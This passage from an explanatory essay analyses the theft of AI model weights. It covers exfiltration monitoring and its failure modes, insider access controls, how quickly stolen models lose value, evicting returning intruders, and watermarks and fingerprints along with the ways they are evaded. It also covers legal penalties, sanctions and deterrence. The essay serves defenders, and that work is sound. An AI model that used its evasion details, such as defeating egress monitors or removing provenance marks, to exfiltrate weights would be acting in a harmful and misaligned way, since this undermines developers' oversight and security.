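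The two studies reach different conclusions about how well the earlier method works. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues used its rule for suspicious tokens to trigger an alarm at the first token classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly all the honest sequences and missed the weaker attacker completely on all four models. This shows that one simple way of using the rule fails, but the earlier paper had left open how to combine the evidence from many tokens. The result also doesn't disprove the 200-fold slowdown, which comes from a limit on how much data could get through. But a developer wanting to cut off traffic automatically would need something closer to the newer method.

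Both studies tested only text, and the table of copying times suggests that speech and video are the bigger problem, because a thief can hide much more stolen data in them. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold a language model's weights physically separate from those that assemble pictures and sound for the customer. An intruder on the language model's servers could then send out only as much data as can be hidden in text. A model that produces video directly would need another check.

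### Which thefts people have time to stop

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* distinguishes fast leaks, which finish before anyone can intervene, from intermediate ones that take days or weeks and slow ones that take months or years.

People can't respond quickly enough to stop a fast transfer. Suppose a security team needs four hours to see an alert, work out what it means and agree to disconnect a server. At 1 gigabit a second, copying a 3.6-terabyte model takes eight hours, so the team can stop it only if the alert arrives in the first half of the transfer. At 10 gigabits a second, the copying takes 48 minutes, and the team will be more than three hours too late even if the alert arrives with the first byte. Real teams may be slower. Palo Alto Networks found that the evidence of an attack was often already in the victim's logs, but that staff had to piece it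 together from several unconnected systems while the attack was under way.

To stop these thefts, the developer needs a system that cuts the connection without waiting for a person. Such a system will sometimes cut off legitimate work. If it raises one false alarm a month and a real theft happens once in ten years, it will interrupt legitimate traffic 120 times for every theft it stops. If that theft would have cost $100 million, the system saves money only if each interruption costs less than about $800,000. A developer could probably accept monthly interruptions to an internal connection that engineers use for large files, but perhaps not to its whole public service.

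The system could also slow a suspicious connection instead of cutting it. If half of the model has left at 10 gigabits a second, the rest will follow in 24 minutes. At a hundredth of that speed, the rest would take 40 hours, which is long enough for somebody to investigate. An engineer making a legitimate transfer would only be annoyed by the delay.

Human investigators can do the most against intermediate leaks. If copying takes 36 days, a four-hour reaction time hardly matters, so the outcome depends almost entirely on how soon somebody notices. The thief would have about a 16 percent chance of finishing if the developer had a 5 percent chance of detecting the theft each day. The thief might also finish early by taking a smaller version of the file, so the developer should base its limits on the smallest usable copy.

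A slow leak gives the developer plenty of time to notice it, but it may never set off an alarm. The developer has to look for it, for example by searching old logs for accounts that behave strangely, so it must keep those logs for much longer than 90 days. The model may have lost much of its value by the time the leak finishes.

### Copies that never cross the network

All these estimates assume that the weights leave over a monitored connection, but an insider could copy them to a portable drive instead. A 4-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, and filling it at 1 gigabyte a second takes about an hour. Brown and colleagues exclude such insiders from their study, and *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* excludes thieves who take hardware or send the weights from a developer's laptop.

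A limit on how much data can leave a developer's network would not have stopped the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, because the leaked copies were already outside the developers' networks. Once a developer gives weights to someone else, its chance of noticing a leak in time depends on the recipient's security.

To catch insiders, the developer has to monitor requests to read the weights. Under ASL-3, an Anthropic employee who needs access must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission is temporary. These checks can stop a theft before any copying begins. They also help against an outsider who has taken over one employee's account.

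ASL-3 does not claim to stop insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. This exclusion is broader than Anthropic's previous one, which covered only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". If each employee has a 2 percent chance of being untrustworthy, as Nevo assumed in his example, a thief who needed approval from a randomly chosen colleague would get an untrustworthy one about one time in 50. The thief would have a better chance by choosing the approver or giving an honest colleague a plausible reason for the request.

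## How long a stolen model keeps its value, and whether intruders return

A stolen model will soon fall behind newer ones, so a competitor or government that wants to keep up with the developer has a reason to steal again. The easiest way is through access it already has. The developer can't recall the first copy, but it can try to shut the thief out before the next model is ready. How much this helps depends on how quickly the first copy loses its value, which happens much faster for some uses than others.

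### How fast a stolen model falls behind

The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks (standardised tests) into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

Many of these changes mattered little, because Epoch counts any higher score as a change of leader, even if the difference is within the margin of error. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for only 23 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro, but the new model scored 154.7 to Gemini's 153.4, so a stolen copy of Gemini would have lost almost no value that day.

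A more useful measure is the time until the thief could have downloaded an equally good model for free. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on the index. This estimate counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one once the closed one is no longer significantly better. If the open model has to score higher, the gap is six months. Epoch AI also found that the top score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate 8 points take almost seven months, which is a rough figure but similar.

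Other estimates of the gap between open and closed models range from three to ten months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives about 4.4 months, based on the length of task that models can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on 3 December. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public ones and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train models for public benchmarks, so the private results are probably a better guide to what a thief would gain.

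A Chinese company or agency would compare the stolen model with the best Chinese one. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation could widen the current gap to as much as nine months. If so, these measures would also make stealing weights more attractive, since a stolen copy would stay ahead for longer and rivals would have fewer other ways to catch up.

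In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. On 70 short hacking tasks, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On simulated company networks, where a model must carry out a long attack by itself, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

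AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed models before anyone can download the same abilities without safeguards. A group that steals a closed model doesn't have to wait. If nobody discovers the theft, hospitals and power companies may plan for several months of preparation time that they don't have.

### What an old model can still do

Recent experience with hacking supports Nevo's view that a dangerous model stays dangerous after better ones appear. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser before users received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. GLM-5.3 was months behind the best closed models, but the existence of better models would not have protected people whose browsers were still vulnerable.

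Still, a theft may add harm for only a limited time, even if the stolen model's abilities don't fade. Suppose open models reach the same dangerous ability six months after the theft. From then on, other groups can get that ability from a free download, so the theft has brought the danger forward by six months.

I would not rely on this too heavily. An attack during those six months could kill people, and that would be no less bad if a similar model later became free to download. Open models may also take much longer to reach a particular ability, for example if their developers remove information about biological weapons from the training data. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

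A thief can also slow a stolen model's loss of value by training it further. Developers usually train a base model first, which is slow and expensive, and then improve its skills and behaviour through post-training. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), GLM-5.3's developer said that it had kept GLM-5.2's base model and that "every gain comes from post-training". GLM-5.3 came out two months after GLM-5.2. A thief with skilled staff and enough chips could improve a stolen model in the same way, without paying to train a base model.

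A competitor could also train its own next model on the stolen model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic has strengthened its defences against distillation, and that developers obscure their models' reasoning to make it harder. Neither measure stops a competitor that runs the stolen model on its own machines. A single theft could therefore help a competitor for longer than the four-month gap suggests, though it would still not get whatever the developer invented afterwards.

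### One theft compared with a year of access

Suppose that a stolen model is four months ahead of the best open one when the thief takes it, and that open models improve steadily. After a month the thief is three months ahead, and after four months the lead is gone. Count one unit of advantage for each month that the thief holds a one-month lead. If the lead at the start is G months, the total is

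G × G ÷ 2,

which comes to 8 units for a lead of four months.

If the developer discovers the theft after t months, the share of the advantage still to come is

((G − t) ÷ G)².

After two months, a quarter of the value is left, so the thief has already had 6 of the 8 units. Even if the authorities found and destroyed every copy that day, the thief would lose only the remaining 2. A spy who copied the model on the first day and went undetected for 122 days, the median in Mandiant's espionage cases, would have used up the whole lead.

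An intruder who stays can renew the lead by copying each new version. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 the following April, with several versions in between, about one every two months. Suppose an intruder takes each version on the day it is ready, and each is again four months ahead. The lead falls from four months to two before the next copy restores it, which adds up to 6 units per version. Six versions over a year give 36 units, and the last copy adds another 2 after the intruder has gone.

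| Lead of each new version | One theft | Every version for a year | Saved by eviction after two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 8 | 38 | 30 (79 percent) |
| 6 months | 18 | 68 | 50 (74 percent) |
| 9 months | 40.5 | 120.5 | 80 (66 percent) |

The last column assumes that the developer discovers the first theft after two months and shuts the intruder out before it can take the second version. With a four-month lead, eviction saves 30 units, 15 times as much as destroying the first copy would have saved. A shorter lead makes each theft less valuable but increases the share of the total loss that comes from later copies. So if models age quickly, late detection can prevent much of the loss from later thefts, though little of the loss from the first.

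The example overstates the intruder's chances in one respect, because every copy gives the developer another chance to notice. If the developer has a 30 percent chance of stopping each one, the intruder gets all six only 12 percent of the time. On the other hand, an intruder inside the network might take models before their release, or models that the developer never releases, and these could be more than four months ahead.

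The units also measure only competitive advantage. A group that wants a model for a single attack may have no use for the next five versions. Evicting such a group protects people mainly if the stolen model isn't good enough for the attack but a later one would be.

### Whether intruders come back

How much eviction helps depends on whether the intruder stays out, and there is good reason to doubt that it will. In the 2018 edition of its annual report, Mandiant looked at former clients whose networks were later monitored by FireEye, its owner at the time. The same attackers, or others with similar motives, had targeted 56 percent of them again within 19 months. Of the customers that had suffered a significant attack, 49 percent suffered another successful one within a year.

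These figures are old and come from companies that sell monitoring. They don't measure how often eviction fails, because "targeted" includes failed attempts and a second attacker may be unrelated to the first. But they do suggest that an organisation worth attacking once usually remains worth attacking, and an AI developer has something new to steal every few months.

Microsoft's experience with one Russian group shows how a returning intruder can use what it took the first time. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that Microsoft was among the organisations the SolarWinds attackers chose to pursue. In January 2024 Microsoft announced that the same group, which it calls Midnight Blizzard, had broken in again. Starting in late November, the attackers had tried common passwords on many accounts until they got into an old test account without two-step login. Through it they reached the email of some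 senior executives and of security and legal staff. Microsoft discovered the intrusion on 12 January and cut off their access.

In March, Microsoft reported that the group was using information from the stolen emails to get into other systems, and had reached some of Microsoft's source code. The emails contained passwords and keys, some of which customers had shared with Microsoft. The group had increased its password guessing in February to as much as ten times the January level. Microsoft said it had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers. But the group got further into Microsoft's own systems even though the company knew who the intruder was and was watching for it.

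American telephone companies had trouble removing Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state group whose presence in several of their networks became public in autumn 2024. In early December, American officials counted at least eight affected companies and said they could not predict when the group would be fully evicted. AT&T and Verizon said later that month that their networks were clear. Cisco, which makes much of the equipment involved, reported in February 2025 that the group had in one case kept access for more than three years. The intruders had mostly logged in with stolen credentials, and had used equipment at one telephone company to reach another's.

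Three years would be long enough to steal about 18 versions of a model if a new version came out every two months. AI developers are younger and smaller than telephone companies and have less old equipment, so they may find it easier to search everything for an intruder. But they change their systems constantly, and they rent computers from other companies and can't search those themselves.

### What thorough eviction requires

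The developer has to find and close every re-entry path, since the intruder needs only one. If there are five paths and the developer has a 90 percent chance of finding each, it finds all five 59 percent of the time. With ten, the chance falls to 35 percent. These figures assume that the developer finds each path independently, which is probably too pessimistic if one search can reveal several. Even at 59 percent, eviction in the four-month example would save almost 18 units on average, compared with 2 from destroying the first copy.

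After the SolarWinds attack, the American cybersecurity agency CISA instructed government departments whose networks the attackers had entered to work out how far the intruders had got, then remove them, and then check that they had gone. CISA warned that the work was complex and that departments would have to disconnect their networks from the internet for three to five days. That would be very costly for a company whose customers use its models around the clock, though it might be able to keep the public service running on separate machines.

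An AI developer would need to do at least the following:

- replace every password, access key and login token that the intruder could have read, including any in emails, chat messages and code;
- replace the keys with which its login system vouches for users, since an intruder who has those can impersonate anyone;
- rebuild affected computers from clean copies, and check network equipment that ordinary security software doesn't cover;
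- remove accounts and permissions that the intruder created;
- check suppliers and cloud accounts that have access to its network.

If an employee took the weights, none of this helps until the developer knows which one.

If the developer closes one of the intruder's ways into the network while still looking for the others, the intruder learns that it has been noticed and may set up new ones. Security teams therefore often watch quietly until they can close everything at once. But the intruder could copy a new model stored on the same network while the team prepares. The developer can avoid most of this risk by first moving the new weights to separate machines, or by encrypting them with a key that the affected network has never held.

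Sometimes the developer can't find out how the intruder got in. In 2023 a Chinese group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge logins and read the email of senior American officials. Microsoft cancelled the key, which made the forged logins useless. But in 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel that investigated major incidents, found that Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. The company therefore could not be certain that the same method wouldn't work on the new key.

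A developer in that position knows its defences failed but not which one. If it trains its next model on the same systems, it has little reason to expect a different result. It could build a new network and check everything it moves from the old one, but that might delay the model by months, and a company under pressure from competitors may prefer to assume the problem is solved. It is much cheaper than building a new network to keep logs for longer so that investigators can trace an old break-in.

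### What else an intruder can take

An intruder who stays in a developer's network can also learn how the developer makes its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report published in July, examines the theft of algorithmic insights, meaning new techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. An insight might be a way to select training data, a post-training method or a trick that makes a finished model run faster.

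Stolen weights give the thief one model that works immediately, whereas stolen insights can't be run but can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore consider some insights more valuable than any single model. They imagine a rival that learned how to train models on human feedback before researchers published the method, and could have used it to make all its later language models much more useful.

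By one estimate, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is nearly a threefold improvement each year. In principle, a rival with a third as many chips as the developer could make up the difference by stealing a year's worth of methods. In practice it would gain less, because researchers published many of the improvements behind that estimate and the rival would have discovered others itself. It would also need chips, data and capable engineers to use what it stole. A criminal group without these could only sell the methods to someone who had them.

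Some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks before other researchers find them or something better replaces them, while others may remain useful for years. A thief with a single copy of the weights may be able to work out some of these insights from the model, but an intruder who reads the developer's code, documents and messages every week gets new ones as they appear. This adds to the harm of leaving an intruder in place, and the 38 units in the example above don't include it.

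Insights are also much harder to guard than weights. A few lines of code, like an encryption key, are small enough to get past an egress limit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways an insight could leak, and the 20 experts they consulted rated those involving people as highly feasible even for unsophisticated thieves. Participants said that an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party could give away an important idea. An audio recorder like the one an OpenAI engineer allegedly hid in a conference room might capture a plan for the next model, though it can't copy a weight file.

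Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means dividing projects so that each person and computer has access to only part of the knowledge. An intruder who takes over one researcher's account then learns little beyond that researcher's work. If the intrusion is discovered, the developer can also narrow down what the intruder might have read. At the levels of protection meant to stop capable states, compartmentalisation could involve isolated buildings and restrictions on travel and remote work, which would slow the developer's own research.

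## Whether thieves can be identified and made to pay

A developer has to know which employee took the weights before it can cut off that person's access, and a government has to know who the thief is before it can punish anyone. The prospect of punishment might also deter the next thief. Identifying who carried out the theft (attribution) is a separate problem from establishing whether a particular model derives from the stolen one (provenance). If a competitor bought a stolen model from the hackers who took it, investigators might recognise the model without ever finding the hackers. They might also know which spy agency stole a model but never see the agency's copy.

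### Finding the thief

A theft of American hacking tools shows how an investigation can go wrong when the thief is an insider. Peter Williams ran Trenchant, a division of the defence contractor L3Harris that finds flaws in software and sells exploits to Western intelligence agencies. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker. In October 2024 the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had obtained some of its tools, according to the journalist Kim Zetter's website, Zero Day. The company opened an internal investigation under Williams's direct oversight. It fired one of his subordinates, and Williams let that person take the blame. He kept stealing and selling even while he was meeting FBI agents about the case.

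Trenchant kept losing tools even after it knew about the theft, because it had removed the wrong person. An AI developer could make the same mistake, since the people who best understand who has access to the weights often have access themselves. Outside investigators would reduce that risk. The thefts ended once the FBI had identified Williams, which was probably the most useful result of the case for his employer.

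When the intruder comes from outside, investigators compare the malware, the servers it contacts and the intruder's habits with those from earlier break-ins. Intelligence agencies may also have informants or access to the intruder's own network. Such evidence can be enough to name individuals, but an intruder who expects this can plant false clues. The malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that pointed to North Korea, but the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack.

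How sure investigators must be about who stole the weights depends on how the finding will be used. A developer can suspend an employee's access on a suspicion. A government can impose sanctions when its officials find the evidence convincing, but a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which can take years to assemble.

### Recognising the stolen model

A watermark or a fingerprint can serve as a test of where a model came from. The developer has to plant a watermark, like the one in Mistral's Miqu, before any theft. A fingerprint is a feature the model already has because of how the developer trained it.

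Brown and colleagues tested a watermark designed for stolen weights. They hid a 128-bit message in one layer of a model, giving the exact time of that copy and its origin, such as the data centre or server. The method spreads each bit over many weights, raising or lowering each one very slightly according to a secret pattern of plus and minus signs. To read a bit, the owner adds up those weights using the same signs. The original values mostly cancel out, while the small changes add up in the same direction.

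If R weights with a standard deviation of σ carry a bit, their ordinary values add up to a random total of around σ√R. A change of γ in each weight adds R × γ. Brown and colleagues set

γ = 6σ ÷ √R,

so the mark adds 6σ√R, six times the typical random total. With a million weights per bit, each would change by only 0.6 percent of σ, too little to affect the model's answers noticeably.

They then trained the marked model further on 1.2 million tokens of text. Fewer than 3 percent of the stored bits flipped, and an error-correcting code recovered the whole message. Computing the mark took a tenth of a second on one GPU, so a developer could give every server its own mark and change it often. If a copy later turned up, the mark would show which server the thief took it from and when. That could help investigators find how the thief got in, and if only a few people had access to that server on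 that day, it might help identify the thief.

The test was mild, though. Brown and colleagues used about 800 times as many tokens when they retrained a compressed copy to repair it. Compression also discards the fine detail of each weight, and the mark consists of that detail. They report no test of whether the mark survives compression, and they state that they did not try to remove it deliberately. So it is unclear whether the watermark would survive the kind of theft that the rest of their study describes.

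A thief can also hide the mark more subtly, for example by reordering the neurons in a layer. The model still gives the same answers, but the owner would look for the mark in the wrong places. The owner can probably undo the reordering by matching each neuron to its counterpart in the original model, which it still has.

Fingerprints need no preparation, so a developer can use them on a model it never marked. *Independence Tests for Language Models*, a 2025 study by Sally Zhu and colleagues at Stanford, describes a test based on the random numbers that fill a model before training. If two models began from separate random numbers, neuron 17 of one has no more in common with neuron 17 of the other than with neuron 300. If one model derives from the other, neurons in the same position tend to stay similar even after a lot of further training. The test compares how well the two models match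 with their neurons in the actual order and after random reorderings. If the models were trained independently, the chance that the actual order gives a better match than all of 9,999 random ones is one in 10,000. The study also includes a version that works when somebody has shuffled the neurons, but that version lacks the same exact guarantee.

Such tests require the suspect's weights. If the suspect only offers its model over the internet, the developer has to recognise it from its answers. Researchers have therefore trained models to give an unusual reply to a secret question, which serves as a fingerprint. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), by Anshul Nasery and colleagues, examined ten recent fingerprinting methods and defeated all of them without making the model much less useful. Some secret questions look so odd that a thief's server can detect them and refuse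 to answer. Other methods expect a reply in exact words, which the server can change. Earlier tests had mostly checked whether a fingerprint survived ordinary retraining, rather than deliberate attempts to get rid of it.

Even access to both models may not settle whether one was derived from the other, as a public dispute in July 2025 shows. An anonymous group called HonestAGI claimed that Huawei's Pangu Pro model was derived from Qwen 2.5, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The group measured how widely the attention weights (those that relate the words in a text to one another) vary in each layer, then compared the two models' layer-by-layer profiles. It reported a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would mean that the profiles have the same shape. Huawei denied having built Pangu Pro by further training another company's model, though it said it had used some open-source code, as the licences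 allow.

A correlation of 0.927 means little until one knows how high unrelated models score. Huawei's defenders applied the same method to pairs of models with no known connection and also got high correlations. Models with similar designs and training methods might well have similar profiles. Zhu and colleagues' test avoids this problem by calculating how often independent models would match by chance. Alibaba had also published Qwen for anyone to reuse, so proof that Huawei had built on it would have shown a failure to give credit rather than a theft of secret weights.

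Both companies had put their weights online, but a spy agency or criminal group that uses a stolen model in secret will not let anyone test it. A provenance test is therefore most useful against a competitor that sells the model, against someone who leaks it, as with Mistral's Miqu, or after the police have seized a thief's disks. In those cases, a developer that missed the break-in may learn of the theft from the test.

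### What thieves have had to pay

Nobody has yet stood trial for stealing the weights of a frontier model, so the closest evidence comes from thefts of other technology.

AMSC, an American company, wrote software that controls the flow of electricity from wind turbines to the grid. Its customer Sinovel, a Chinese turbine maker, had contracted to buy more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services. In March 2011 Sinovel persuaded an AMSC engineer in Austria to secretly download the source code. According to the US Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*, AMSC then lost more than $1 billion in shareholder value and almost 700 jobs, over half of its workforce. Prosecutors brought charges in June 2013, and a jury convicted Sinovel in January 2018. The judge put AMSC's losses at over $550 million and imposed the maximum fine of $1.5 million.

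AMSC got more from its $57.5 million settlement with Sinovel, which covered about a tenth of the loss. Sinovel paid it in Chinese currency to AMSC's Chinese subsidiary, according to Caixin Global's *Sinovel to Pay More Than $50 Million in Trade-Secrets Case* (2018). The three people prosecutors had charged were living in China and Serbia.

The Sinovel case depended partly on a mistake that a careful thief would avoid. Sinovel had installed the stolen software in several turbines in Massachusetts, where the victim could have it examined, and the American builders of those turbines helped the investigators. A thief who runs stolen weights only in a data centre in its own country doesn't give the victim a copy to examine.

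The case of Fujian Jinhua, a state-owned Chinese maker of memory chips, went very differently. Its American competitor Micron accused it of using stolen designs obtained through its Taiwanese partner UMC. In late October 2018, the US government barred American companies from selling to Jinhua without a licence. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), Jinhua's new factory, with technology that was probably American in origin, threatened the long-term survival of American suppliers.

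Jinhua had been within months of full-scale production of about 60,000 silicon wafers a month, according to the South China Morning Post. Engineers from its foreign suppliers left so quickly that many Jinhua employees learned of it only afterwards. More than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers UMC had sent also went home. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* reports that production was due to stop by March 2019 as imported materials ran out.

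UMC pleaded guilty in a deal in which prosecutors dropped their most serious charges, and it settled with Micron (Taipei Times, 2023). But in February 2024, more than five years after the US government blacklisted Jinhua, an American judge acquitted the company because prosecutors had failed to prove that it had misappropriated Micron's data (Air Freight News, *Chinese chipmaker cleared in US criminal trade secrets case*). The heaviest penalty in any of these cases therefore fell on a company that no court found guilty. The acquittal doesn't show that Jinhua was innocent, but it does show that a government can do great damage to a company on evidence that later fails in court. A government that punishes an AI company within weeks of a theft will run the same risk.

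Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took material much closer to model weights. Between May 2022 and May 2023, he uploaded confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of them into a supercomputer. Meanwhile, he was involved with one Chinese technology company and was founding another, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, he had an intern use his Google ID card to make it seem he was in the office while he was in China.

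In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not proved that Ding had that intent or knowledge at the time. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, this was more than the usual range of zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the crime. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives the fine as $25,000, while *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives it as $2,500. The government has appealed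 to restore the espionage counts, and Ding has appealed his conviction.

Williams, who sold the hacking tools, got the longest sentence. In February 2026 a judge sent him to prison for 87 months and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with a house, watches and jewellery. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026) reports that he admitted costing his employer $35 million. In May the court ordered him to pay $10 million to Trenchant and its parent company.

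| Case | From the first theft to the penalty | Main penalty | What the victim got |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sinovel | 7 years | Fine of $1.5 million | $57.5 million of a loss above $550 million |
| Fujian Jinhua | Sales ban in 2018, acquittal in 2024 | Loss of suppliers | A settlement with UMC |
| Ding | More than 4 years | Just under a year in prison | An order for about $189,000 |
| Williams | Up to 4 years | 87 months in prison | An order for $10 million of a $35 million loss |

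Compensation moves part of the victim's loss to the thief but prevents none of the harm to others. It might matter a lot to an AI developer whose customers left for a cheaper copy of its model, but it would mean very little after a biological attack. Even the quickest of these courts took so long that a stolen model would have lost its lead over the best open models well before the verdict.

### When sanctions hurt

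Governments can act sooner if they don't wait for a court. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of January 2023 allows the United States to sanction foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, a significant theft of American trade secrets. On 24 February 2026, the day Williams was sentenced, the government imposed sanctions on the Russian broker, which operates as Operation Zero, on its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and on several associates. This was the first use of the act, according to Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* (2026). The Treasury also acted against the network under an older order on cyberattacks.

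In October the State Department sanctioned Ding's company Zhisuan, along with the Chinese start-up programme MiraclePlus and three of its affiliates. The department said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan and said the sanctions came without warning, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026).

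The words "benefited from" could let a government sanction a company if a provenance test showed that it was selling the stolen model, even if the government never found out who broke into the developer's network. The government would still have to believe that the company knew where the model came from. Against a commercial user of stolen weights, a reliable provenance test might therefore be more useful than reliably identifying the thief.

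The effect of such a sanction depends on how much the target needs the country that imposes it. Jinhua bought its machines mainly from three American manufacturers and could not quickly replace them. MiraclePlus, which backs start-ups that are considering share sales in Hong Kong, quickly began talks to get its sanctions lifted, which suggests that it has something to lose. Operation Zero sells to the Russian government and other customers outside NATO, and it probably needs American banks much less. The sanctions might still frighten its future suppliers, who will also know that the government took Williams's house in Washington.

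A Chinese AI company that used stolen weights would fall somewhere between these cases. It may want customers, investors and rented computers abroad, and sanctions could cut it off from all of them. But the United States already restricts the sale of its best AI chips to China, so it can't use the same restriction again as a punishment. A company that has already lost access to the chips also has more reason to steal a finished model and less to fear if the theft is detected. A government could keep more leverage by allowing some trade on condition of good behaviour, but it would then have to accept whatever the company does with the chips in the meantime.

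An intelligence agency has no customers to lose, and financial penalties won't deter a terrorist group whose members expect to die in their attack.

Sanctions also harm the country that imposes them. Caixin Global's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (2018) reports that two weeks after the ban on Jinhua, the American equipment maker Applied Materials gave a weak sales forecast, partly because it had counted on Jinhua's orders. After the sanctions on Zhisuan, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified "necessary measures" in return, according to the Associated Press's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

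Some harm also continues whatever happens to the thief. Two former L3Harris employees told TechCrunch that Trenchant had developed at least part of Coruna, a toolkit for breaking into iPhones. According to TechCrunch's report, quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, Russian spies used Coruna against Ukrainians, and Chinese criminals then used it on a large scale to steal money. It is unclear whether Coruna was among the tools Williams sold. If it was, neither his prison sentence nor the sanctions on the broker could stop the criminals from using it.

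### Whether punishment deters theft

Punishment protects weights mainly if it discourages people from stealing them. For a thief who weighs up costs and benefits, it does so if

chance of discovery × chance of identification × chance of enforcement × penalty > gain.

Suppose, for illustration, that the developer has a 50 percent chance of discovering the theft, investigators then have a 60 percent chance of identifying the thief, and there is a 30 percent chance that the thief is within the courts' reach. The thief then faces a 9 percent chance of punishment, so the penalty would have to be about 11 times the gain to deter the theft. RAND's figure for training GPT-4 was $78 million. Deterring a thief who hoped to save that amount would take a penalty worth around $870 million, far more than any court imposed in the cases above.

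These chances multiply, so it makes sense to improve the smallest. Raising the developer's chance of discovering the theft from 50 to 90 percent would raise the chance of punishment from 9 to about 16 percent. If the government could instead reach the thief 90 percent of the time, the chance of punishment would rise to 27 percent. Better detection after the copying therefore has only a limited effect on thieves who live beyond the victim's reach. The threat of prison deters insiders who live in the victim's country more strongly than thieves abroad, and most people probably fear prison more than a supposedly equivalent fine.

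Some people read the events of 2014 and 2015 as evidence that states can also be deterred. In May 2014 the United States charged five officers of a Chinese military unit with hacking a trade union and American companies, including makers of steel, aluminium and solar panels. None of the officers has stood trial in the United States. In September 2015, after American officials let it be known that they were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would hack, or knowingly support hacking, to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage.

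*Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the security company FireEye, examined 72 groups that the company believed were based in China. The number of networks in which they were active each month had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, but a fall this large is unlikely to be just noise.

The cause of the decline is much less clear. It began in the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't have started it. The indictments fit the timing better. But Xi was also reorganising the Chinese military and fighting corruption in it, and some officers may have been hacking companies for their own profit. FireEye thought several of these causes had contributed. It also found that the remaining intrusions were more focused. Some groups may have become harder to detect, which would reduce the number of discovered intrusions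 even if those groups were still stealing.

The effect does not seem to have lasted. In December 2018 the United States charged two men it linked to China's Ministry of State Security with a hacking campaign against companies in at least a dozen countries. Some of the hacking may have moved from the military to the ministry, whose hackers were generally better at hiding.

A similar agreement probably wouldn't protect model weights. The 2015 promise covered theft for commercial advantage but not spying for national security, which the United States was careful not to give up. A frontier model is useful for both, so a government that stole one could claim it wanted to understand a military threat. The American threat of sanctions was also more credible then, because Chinese companies had more business in the United States to lose. Still, the episode is some evidence that public accusations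 and a credible threat to trade can together change a state's behavior for a few years. If that could be repeated, even a few years would help a developer a lot, because its models become outdated in months.

### Measures against distillation

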